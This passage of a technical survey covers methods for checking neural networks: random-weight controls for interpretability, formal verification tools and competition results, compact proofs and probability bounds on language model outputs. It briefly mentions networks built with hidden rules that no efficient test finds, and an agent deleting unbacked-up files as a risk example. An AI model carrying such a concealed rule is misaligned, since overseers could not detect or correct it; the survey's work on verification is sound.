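Another safeguard is to test the map on new material. Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on unseen sentences with familiar names, but failed when the test sentences contained only new names. Testing only on sentences similar to the training set would not have revealed this. Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction, but they too think that prediction and generalisation should help decide which maps to allow. They point out that philosophers faced the same difficulty decades ago when defining what it means for a physical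 system to run a program. Early definitions required only some mapping from the system's states to the program's, and many philosophers concluded from a series of "triviality arguments" that this was too lax.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many spots, without correcting for this, that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Heat maps of important pixels, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

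Another method on that list is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property of the input from a network's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used probes on the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and the trained model's probes were not significantly better at any layer. A network with random weights still responds differently to different words, so a probe can learn which responses go with positive reviews.

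Trained networks sometimes pass this kind of control. In a small Pythia model, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Much of that information was already in the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. Still, probes on the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than probes on random ones, so training had added something.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with learned weights and, as a control, on versions with random weights. A language model then wrote a description of each feature, and they scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for learned and random weights.

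Training changed the features that the autoencoders found, but the usual score didn't reflect the change. With random weights, most of a feature's activity tended to come from one token or a few, whereas features in later layers of trained networks were less tied to particular tokens. The score separated trained from random networks better in small models. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

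In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each direction in the dictionary had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. The resulting features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders. However, the autoencoder can still learn a lot within that limit. With one type of autoencoder, the normal version accounted for 85% of the variation in the activations, the version with limited movement for 79%, and a version whose directions couldn't move at all for 58%.

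Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers in which 3,200 known features overlapped. Some features were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from a dictionary that is mostly wrong.

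A random control also has to match the claim it is used to support. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. This difference did not show that the selected neurons stored facts about capitals. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so there was no sign that they held information about any particular city.

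### Treating explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers report an explanation the way statisticians report an estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. They would then report the size of the error, how much the explanation changes with new data or different settings, how it compares with explanations of random networks, and which competing explanations remain.

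The comparison with random networks is a standard significance test. If we apply the same method to 100 random networks and k of them score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1)/101, or about 1% when k is 0. With only 20 random networks, the p-value is just below 5% if none scores as high as the trained one. The test doesn't require retraining the network under study.

Error bars alone don't show whether other explanations fit equally well. Consider a network whose input X is on or off. Neurons A and B both copy X, and the output is on if either neuron is on. If we delete either neuron, the output is still right for both values of X. So A alone, B alone, and A and B together are all circuits that reproduce the network's output perfectly. More runs would make us more certain that all three work, but wouldn't help us choose between them.

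A different experiment can distinguish between these explanations. If we force A on while X is off, the network's output turns on, but it would stay off if the circuit contained only B. Forcing B on rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit containing both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the competing explanations. Until someone finds them, the paper recommends reporting all the surviving explanations instead of picking one.

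*Explanation Multiplicity* examines cases where people receive an explanation as evidence and can't repeat the analysis. It finds that circuits changed when the analyst made different but equally defensible choices. This matters most in such cases because a regulator who sees only one circuit can't tell how many others could have been extracted from the same network.

### Whether usefulness or simplicity is enough

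Méloux and colleagues consider the argument that uniqueness may not matter, because an explanation that lets people predict and control a network is adequate even if others would work equally well. Physicists similarly use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian version of classical mechanics, whichever is more convenient, although the two posit different underlying entities.

But those two theories make the same predictions everywhere, whereas two explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs researchers have tried. Suppose neuron A in the example copies X on all the tested inputs but stays off on some unusual one, while B still copies X. Anyone relying on the circuit that contains only A would predict the wrong output for that input. They could not have foreseen the error from the tests, because the circuit containing only B had succeeded just as often.

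A list of competing explanations is more useful here than a single explanation. If they all predict the same output for a new input, we don't need to know which one is right, and if they disagree, we know to test that input. This works only if the list includes the correct explanation, and so far researchers have been able to list every candidate only for tiny networks.

Others would choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind for mechanistic interpretability. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, however, simplicity didn't single out one explanation. In the network with neurons A and B, two one-neuron circuits are equally simple, and each gives wrong predictions when we force on the neuron it leaves out.

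Even when one explanation is the simplest, it may be wrong. A complicated rule that gives the right outputs on the training examples has no more error than a simple one, so reducing the error doesn't by itself favour the simple rule. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore assumes that training produced a simple rule in this particular network. That assumption is hard to check even in small networks. For example, researchers have disputed how small networks learn modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face). To rely on the explanation for new kinds of input, we would need evidence that the same assumption was correct for similar networks whose rules we already know.

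## Mathematical proof of how a network will behave

We can sometimes prove what a network will do on inputs we haven't tried, without explaining how it works. This is called *formal verification*. We did it by hand when we proved that the two-neuron XOR network never outputs more than 1, but for larger networks we need a verifier to find the proofs automatically.

### How a verifier works

The XOR network computes h1 = relu(x1 + x2) and h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1), and outputs h1 − 2×h2. The property we want to prove is that the output is at most 1. The input set is every pair of numbers between 0 and 1, including fractions, so we can't simply try them all. Instead we work out the range of each neuron, layer by layer:

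- x1 + x2 is between 0 and 2, so h1 is between 0 and 2.
- x1 + x2 − 1 is between −1 and 1, so h2 is between 0 and 1.
- The output is therefore at least 0 − 2×1 = −2 and at most 2 − 2×0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose, since the real output stays between 0 and 1. The upper bound of 2 combines h1 = 2 with h2 = 0, which can't happen. h1 is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then h2 is 1. Calculating each neuron's range separately ignores that both neurons depend on the same inputs. In a deep network, the bounds usually get looser from layer to layer.

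One remedy is to split the problem into cases, as in the earlier proof. The sum inside h1 is never negative, so only h2 has to be split into "off" and "on" cases, and the output is at most 1 in both. But a network with 50 undecided neurons could need 2^50 cases, so verifiers tighten the bounds where they can before splitting.

For example, relu(z) is never less than z/2, whether z is positive or negative. So h2 is at least (x1 + x2 − 1)/2. Since h1 is x1 + x2 here, the output is at most (x1 + x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = 1. This proves the property without splitting any neurons. Any slope from 0 to 1 would also give a valid bound, but slopes of 0 and 1 both give an upper bound of 2. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds and then splits neurons where it still has to.

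A verifier usually also looks for a counterexample, an input in the set that breaks the property. It can therefore end with a proof, a counterexample, or no answer in the time allowed. A verifier is *sound* if it never "proves" something false, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer eventually.

### What no verifier can do

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as is searching for a small circuit that works on one input. Katz and colleagues published the verification result in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

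The first half has to show that we can check a counterexample quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, and they didn't show that a suitable one could be written down with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are on and which are off. Given that pattern, the network reduces to a weighted sum, and linear programming, a standard fast method, either finds a suitable input or shows that none exists for that pattern.

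The second half of the proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network, so that a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT. The original construction treated inputs close to 0 as "false" and inputs close to 1 as "true", which allowed inputs that matched no solution of the formula. Sälzer and Lange repaired this too, so the theorem stands. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. The problem becomes easy if the number of relu neurons stays below a fixed limit, which confirms that the neurons' on-off cases make it hard.

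Transformers are harder to verify, at least in theory. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether any text makes a given transformer produce a given output. For idealised transformers, which can read texts of any length and calculate with unlimited precision, the question is *undecidable*, meaning no program can answer it correctly for every transformer, however long it runs. It remains undecidable even if the number of digits used in the calculations grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

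Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues proved that under this limit the question is decidable but still NEXPTIME-hard. Checking a proposed answer to a problem in NEXPTIME can take exponential time, and no fast method solves the hardest of these problems, whether or not P equals NP.

In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied transformers in which each attention step picks out exactly one position in the text. They showed that basic verification questions about these transformers are complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory, which is at least as hard as NEXPTIME. This is because a fairly small transformer can count up to 2^(2^N), where N grows with its size. That number already has 309 digits when N = 10, so the shortest text that triggers some behaviour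 can be too long for anyone to type.

A real language model only accepts texts up to a maximum length. Sälzer and colleagues showed that with such a limit the question is decidable even for idealised transformers. It is NP-complete if we measure the running time against the maximum length itself. So the undecidability theorem is no obstacle to verifying real models, although the NP-completeness result may be. Switching to another design probably wouldn't help much, as *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) reports similar limits for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

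None of these theorems rules out a sound verifier that sometimes returns no answer. They also concern the worst case, so we need to look at how verifiers perform on actual networks.

### What verifiers can handle now

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of thirteen verifiers on 24 sets of problems in the main track. The main track had 16 sets the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on some of the sets.

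| Network | Weights | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice to turn obeys stated rules | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to the pixels | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after tiny changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |
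| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

Verifiers have improved a lot. The collision-avoidance problems originally took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. Three tools have since settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Another set encoded 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, as ReLU networks. Four tools settled all of them, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

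The perfect score on the largest network doesn't mean that size no longer matters, because some of its problems changed only a single pixel, whereas the organisers of the two harder image sets had removed problems that a simple method could already prove. Architecture matters too. The image transformers had only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this set contains almost no false properties, so it may not expose a verifier that wrongly reports proofs. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track.

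The largest language models have trillions of weights, more than 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition and more than ten million times as many as the largest transformer whose pixel problems appear in the table. The sentence classifier is less relevant than it sounds, because a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only the tiny network that classifies those numbers.

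Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers marked as incorrect, and the winner had one. The tools don't have to supply a proof that a separate program could check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Many verifiers also model exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an input very close to the limit may break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

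AI may speed up building verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Most of these properties cover only small neighbourhoods of particular inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove a claim about a network's performance across all inputs, and used an explanation of how the network works to shorten the proof.

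Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks had one layer and no ReLU neurons, and gave the right answer on 99.92% of inputs on average. The researchers found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

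We want to prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of inputs". There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs of four numbers, so we can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all. This soon becomes impossible for longer lists.

A shorter proof relies on the network blending the numbers it attends to. Suppose the input is 7, 50, 12, 30. If the network gives the right answer on simpler inputs that contain 50, end in 30 and include at most one of the other two numbers, it must also be right on this one. So we only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs also replace parts of the network with simplified versions and put a limit on the error this causes.

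| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern to group inputs | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 such strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, and some guaranteed only a minimum accuracy of almost zero for networks that are nearly always right.

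They trace much of this loss to what they call structureless noise. The network calculates its attention scores by multiplying several tables of weights. In the combined table, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so we could ignore the rest with little error. But multiplying the tables takes computation that a short proof is meant to avoid. If we simplify each table separately instead, each leaves a small remainder that nobody can explain, and we then have to prove a limit on the remainders' combined effect.

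Suppose 100 leftover terms are each either +0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1 in either direction. But a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for all the signs being the same, which gives a total of 10 in either direction. The gap can widen with each further multiplication. In the experiment, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the error itself, so the guarantee was worthless.

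Adding up the signs would fix the problem, but that means doing the long calculation again. Gross and colleagues suspect that such errors often cancel without any short explanation. If so, proofs about large networks will be either very long or very weak, even when people understand the main mechanism well. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore explore estimates without certainty in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), where they assume that quantities are unrelated unless someone shows otherwise.

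*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also recommends using compact proofs to test explanations, since an accurate and simple explanation should give a strong guarantee from a short proof. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger when the simplified version was closer to the real network. A wrong explanation can lead to a weak guarantee but not a false one, because the proof bounds the error for the network's actual weights. This makes compact proofs safer than checking an explanation on sample inputs, although two rival explanations might still give equally good proofs.

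### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs. They then use a verifier to try to prove that, for every image near the samples, the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount.

They also addressed a problem with deleting components. A deleted component has to be set to some value, usually zero or its average, and the choice can determine whether a circuit seems to work. For the digit classifier, they tested circuits against every value the deleted neurons could take on images near the samples. Only 58% of the circuits found by setting neurons to zero and 56% of those found by using averages matched the network. The verified circuits all passed and were slightly smaller, with 17 neurons on average instead of 19 or 20. But each took about twelve minutes to find, while the others took a fraction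 of a second.

Combining the two guarantees can also keep unnecessary parts out of the circuit. A search that removes one component at a time can leave such parts in, as in the toy network with duplicate components. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, requiring the circuit to work for every value the deleted components could take makes this search end with a minimal circuit, though not necessarily the smallest one. Putting a component back then never breaks the circuit, because its real value was already one of the values allowed.

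### Writing down what "safe" means

A verifier needs the property to be proved as a formula about the network's inputs and outputs. Nobody knows how to write "causes no harm" in this form. Whether a sentence about drug doses does harm depends on who reads it, what illness they have and what they do next, and none of this is in the sentence. The verifier also needs a formula for the set of inputs the proof covers, and there isn't one for "every question a patient might ask".

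Even for images, we can't write down which arrays of pixels are pictures of a stop sign, so researchers instead prove that the network's label for one particular photograph stays the same when the pixels change slightly. This property is useful, but a network that gives every image the same label has it too. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), most work on verifying networks had until then concerned this kind of property.

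Some of the competition's designers tried to prove something closer to what people care about. They took a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera and added a second network that generates camera images from the aircraft's position and heading. This lets the proof cover a whole range of positions, but only for images the second network can generate, and a real camera may capture different ones.

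The sentence classifier has a similar weakness. Its designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, turned them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A paraphrase they didn't generate could fall outside the box. Some points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples in this set might never occur in use.

Many researchers still think proof is the best route to safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world in which the AI acts, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will keep to the specification if the model is right. They favor proof partly because testing can only sample what a system does. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, that someone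 can build a network with a hidden rule that no efficient test of its outputs will find.

Checking a proof is also mechanical, so people could accept one written by an AI system they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker and the statement being proved. The proof could be about a plan that an AI proposes, such as a schedule for a power station, so that nobody has to verify trillions of weights.

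Critics focus on the model of the world and the specification. A proof about a model applies to reality only as far as the model is accurate, and a general-purpose assistant would need a model of human bodies, institutions and behaviour that nobody has. If the specification leaves out some kind of harm, a system can satisfy it and still do that harm. Better verifiers don't remove either problem. AI could help people write models and specifications, but someone would still have to judge whether these were right, because a proof can't establish that.

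These objections are weaker for systems with a narrow task, where engineers already have good models and written limits. One set of problems in the competition uses networks that predict the best settings for a power grid, and the properties to check include limits on voltages and on the power each line carries. The winner settled 68 of the 69 problems in this set, but its designers acknowledge that the changes in electricity demand they considered don't exactly follow physical laws.

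## Calculating the exact probability of an outcome over many steps

A language model that draws its tokens at random gives every token at least a tiny probability at every step, so verifiers usually can't prove that a bad output never occurs. We would rather know how likely a bad outcome is. Anyone with the weights can calculate the exact probability of each next token, but this doesn't give them the probability of an event that can happen in many ways, such as an agent deleting a file before backing it up.

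### Adding up every sequence

The probability of a sequence of tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The probability of an outcome is the sum of these products over every sequence in which the outcome occurs.

Here is a model that writes three symbols, each of them A or B. Its probabilities depend on everything it has written so far.

| Text so far | A comes next | B comes next |
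|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| AA | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| AB | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| BA | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| BB | 0.5 | 0.5 |

How likely is it that an A appears somewhere before a B? This happens in four of the eight possible sequences:

- AAB: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.030
- ABA: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.060
- ABB: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.240
- BAB: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096

The answer is the total, 0.426.

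A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 100,000^200, or 10^1000, different sequences in 200 steps. We can stop following some branches early, as we could have at AB, where the third symbol no longer matters. But even if only two tokens were possible at each step, there would be 2^200 sequences, or about 10^60.

Some probabilities are still easy to calculate, such as the probability of one particular token sequence or of an outcome that depends only on the first few tokens. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of a probability that is hard to calculate, that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". We could calculate it directly if the model drew every token independently of the others, but such a model would write poorly.

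### Why a Markov chain is easier

Suppose that only the last symbol mattered, so that A and B were equally likely after any A, while after any B the probability of A was always 0.3 and that of B was 0.7. This is a *Markov chain*, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. After two steps, the text is AA with probability 0.30 or BA with probability 0.12. Both end in A, so the same probabilities apply to whatever follows, and we can merge them into a single entry with probability 0.42. AB, with probability 0.30, already counts as a success. The total probability of success is 0.30 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.51.

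Merging saves little work over three steps but much more over many, because the number of entries stays the same while the number of sequences keeps multiplying. At each step, we only need to consider moves from every state to every other. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) point out in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* that the number of multiplications therefore grows with the number of steps times the square of the number of states. With 100,000 states and 200 steps, that is about two trillion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

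In the table's model, the next symbol is B with probability 0.1 after AA and 0.8 after BA, so we have to track AA and BA separately even though both end in A.

Strictly speaking, a language model is a Markov chain too. It can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) defines its state as all the tokens it can currently read. Two different texts are therefore different states, at least until the oldest tokens drop out of view, so almost none can be merged. For OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, the paper estimates about 10^9632 possible moves between states.

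A trained model may still treat many histories almost alike, such as two paraphrases of the same request. If we could sort histories into groups and prove that the model behaves the same way within each group, the sum would have fewer terms. We would need to know what information the model retains from earlier text, and researchers struggle to extract rules of this kind. An easier option is to train a simpler model, of a type that makes such sums easy to compute, to imitate the language model's continuations. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) takes this approach. The sums are then exact for the simpler model, but their accuracy for the original depends on how closely the simpler model imitates it.

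### A formula hidden in a text

Pachet and Roy (2026) proved in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that no fast method of computing this sum works for every model unless P = NP. A slightly simplified version of their short proof follows.

Take any logical formula with m on-off variables. Build a model that first writes m random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, which together give a setting of the variables. The model then checks the formula and writes "yes" if this setting makes it true and "no" otherwise. Every step is easy to compute, and each setting has probability 1/2^m, so

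P("yes") = (number of solutions) / 2^m

For the formula "(a or b) and c", three of the eight settings make it true, so the probability of "yes" is 3/8. Multiplying this probability by 2^m, the number of possible settings, gives the number of solutions. A fast way to calculate the probability for every such model would therefore also be a fast way to count solutions. This makes calculating the probability #P-hard. Even deciding whether the probability is above zero is NP-hard, because it is positive exactly when the formula has a solution.

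Real language models never give a token a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so for them the answer to the second question is always yes. The exact probability is still hard to calculate. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used only probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 in a similar proof in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* They made the wrong branches so unlikely that together they add less than half a solution to the count, so rounding gives the right number.

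Their theorem concerns the probability that a model writes one given text. We can split the same text into tokens in many ways ("Tokens" can be "Tok" + "ens" or "Tok" + "en" + "s"), so this probability is also a sum, with one term for each split. The abstract of their paper has more than 10^267 possible splits. The standard split usually holds nearly all the probability, so multiplying the probabilities of its tokens is enough. One exception is the string "Hypnopaturist", for which the standard split had 0.04% of the probability and another split had 99.5%.

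Other outcomes may offer no such shortcut, because people give capable models hard problems. Someone could put the formula in the prompt and ask the model to choose random bits for the variables, then say whether they satisfy the formula. If the model complied, calculating the probability of "yes" would be as hard as counting the formula's solutions, even though nobody had built that difficulty into the model's weights.

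Despite the theorem, we can still estimate the probability by running the model 10,000 times and counting how often the outcome occurs. The estimate will usually be within a percentage point of the true probability, whatever the formula. With a sample of that size, we can't distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero, so researchers use special methods for rare outcomes, like those in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026).

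### Counting unsafe inputs

A network that gives a single answer makes no random draws, and neither does a language model if the software always picks the most likely token. Chance then enters only through the input, so we have to add up inputs instead of sequences. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies the share of inputs on which a network breaks a safety property. It shows that counting unsafe inputs is #P-complete by matching the solutions of a formula one-to-one with the unsafe inputs of a network.

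One exact method counts all of a network's unsafe inputs, whereas a standard verifier stops at the first one it finds. The method divides the set of inputs into pieces and uses a verifier to search each piece for one unsafe input and one safe input. If the verifier proves that a piece has no unsafe inputs, or no safe ones, that piece is finished. Otherwise, the method cuts the piece in half and repeats the search on each half. In a toy network that takes two numbers between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals, the method found that 8,951 of the 10,201 possible input pairs were unsafe, or 87.7%.

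The computing time rises quickly. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, exact counting took more than three hours. With five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours. Marzari and colleagues therefore also developed a randomised method that gives a range with at least 99% confidence. For one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the method took four hours to show that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs broke the property.

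Plain sampling would have done better in this case. If we tried 10,000 random inputs and about 3% were unsafe, we would get a range less than one percentage point wide at the same confidence, and it would take a few seconds. Splitting up the inputs is more useful when we want to know which regions are unsafe, so that engineers can block them. The percentage also weights all inputs equally, although some are more likely than others in real encounters between aircraft.

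### Combining search and sampling

Boyd and colleagues set out to estimate probabilities of this kind for any model that predicts a sequence one step at a time. One of their examples is the probability that a student on an online course hands in an assignment before leaving the page. They sorted such questions into types and worked out how much computation an exact answer takes in terms of V, the number of possible symbols, and K, the number of steps.

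| Question | Approximate cost of an exact answer |
|---|---|
| What comes next? | 1 |
| What comes K steps from now? | V^(K−1) |
| Does A first appear at step K? | (V−1)^(K−1) |
| Does A appear before B, looking K steps ahead? | (V−2)^K |
| Does A appear exactly n times in K steps? | (V−1)^(K−n), times the number of ways to place the n As |

Estimating the probability of an uncommon event by running the model normally and counting wastes most of the runs. Boyd and colleagues use a form of *importance sampling*, which forces every run to produce the event and then corrects for the forcing. Suppose we want the probability that A first appears at step 3. We forbid A at the first two steps and require it at the third. If the permitted symbols had total probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05 at the three steps, the run counts as 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.036. The average of these values over many runs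 is an unbiased estimate of the probability.

The alternative is to search for the most likely sequences in which the event occurs and add up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true probability, but it omits any sequences the search didn't reach. The paper's hybrid method searches first and then samples from the remaining sequences.

The tests compared search, importance sampling and a hybrid of the two on customer reviews, app use, online courses and the individual letters of Shakespeare's plays, with 29 to 98 possible symbols and up to 11 steps. For the same amount of computation, the hybrid was the most accurate on all four. Search did badly with GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, because the probability was spread over too many sequences. Using roughly a thousand runs of the network to look four steps ahead, search had a median error of 82% of the true value and importance sampling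 had one of 13%.

The advantage of forced runs over plain sampling shrank as the number of steps grew. For more than four steps, Boyd and colleagues couldn't calculate the true values, so they compared their estimates with a much larger sample. All these figures are about the model's own predictions, so if the model is wrong about students, a precise estimate of its predictions will be wrong about them too.

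### Guaranteed bounds for short responses

More recent work looks for bounds that are certain to contain the exact probability. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, always extend the likeliest unfinished sequence, and keep track of how much probability they have settled. In the three-symbol model, it would work like this:

1. Extend the empty text, then A. AB has already succeeded, so the answer is at least 0.30.
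2. Extend B. BB can't succeed in the one step that is left, which rules out 0.28, so the answer is at most 0.72.
3. Extend AA. AAB succeeds and AAA fails, so the answer is between 0.33 and 0.45.
4. Extend BA. Nothing is left open, and the answer is 0.426.

The bounds are correct no matter when the calculation stops. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other order of extending sequences settles every sequence above a given probability in fewer runs of the network.

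Wadhwa and colleagues tried this on five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights. In one test, the models completed a piece of C or C++ code, and a prompt counted as risky if more than 10% of the probability went to insecure completions. Each response had at most 32 tokens, and each prompt took about two minutes. The method left 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows very quickly as responses get longer.

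On toxic language, their method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method. But the comparison required guaranteed bounds from both, so the sampling method could count only the probability of the responses it had drawn. Without that requirement, if 60% of the responses to a prompt are toxic, a few dozen runs are enough to show beyond reasonable doubt that the true figure is above 10%. Guaranteed bounds are worth the extra work mainly where people won't accept a small chance of error.

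How far such a search gets depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities are. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) examined a small version of GPT-2 that plans the manufacturing steps for a machine part, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. They cut off unlikely branches and stopped after 20 tokens. For a well-trained version, the tree had 18 states on average, and the bounds on the probability of a valid plan were 97.4% and 100%. For a version trained on 1% of the data, the tree had 934 states, and the bounds were 13% and 99%. A third version got every test question right when it always picked the most likely token, but the search could confirm only about 91% of its probability as belonging to valid plans.

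The probability of a sequence falls as it gets longer, even when each token is very likely. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at each of 200 steps, the most likely sequence has a probability of only 0.99^200, or about 13%. The other 87% is spread over a huge number of sequences that each differ from it by at least one token.

Some researchers give up part of the guarantee to make the calculation manageable. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) keeps only the few most likely tokens at each step and calculates exact probabilities for the remaining outputs, so it leaves out anything the dropped tokens could have led to. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's activations to guess which branches are likely to end in harmful text, and explores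 those first. This method can prove that harm has at least a certain probability, even a very small one, but it can't prove that a model is safe, because unexplored branches might lead to harm.

### When the world responds

An agent's text alternates with outside responses, such as search results, error messages and replies from people. The probability of a whole run is still the product of its step probabilities, but the weights determine only the probabilities of the agent's own steps.

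Suppose an agent is about to delete some files that have no backup. It first runs a program that checks for one, and this program wrongly reports a backup with probability q. We know from the weights that the agent deletes the files with probability 0.95 if the program reports a backup, and 0.01 if it doesn't. The files are lost with probability

0.95 × q + 0.01 × (1 − q)

This comes to 1.1% if q is 0.1%, and 5.7% if q is 5%. We can't determine q by studying the network, because q is a property of the checking program.

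One way to handle this is to use ranges. If we know nothing about q, the probability of the loss could be anywhere between 1% and 95%. If we can show that q is between 0.1% and 5%, the range narrows to 1.1–5.7%. Spieker and colleagues cite earlier work that analyses neural controllers together with their surroundings. It uses *Markov decision processes*, which leave some choices open, and a version of them that allows ranges of probabilities. The method needs a list of everything that might happen in the system's surroundings. Engineers can write one for a simple controller, but hardly for an agent that reads the open internet.

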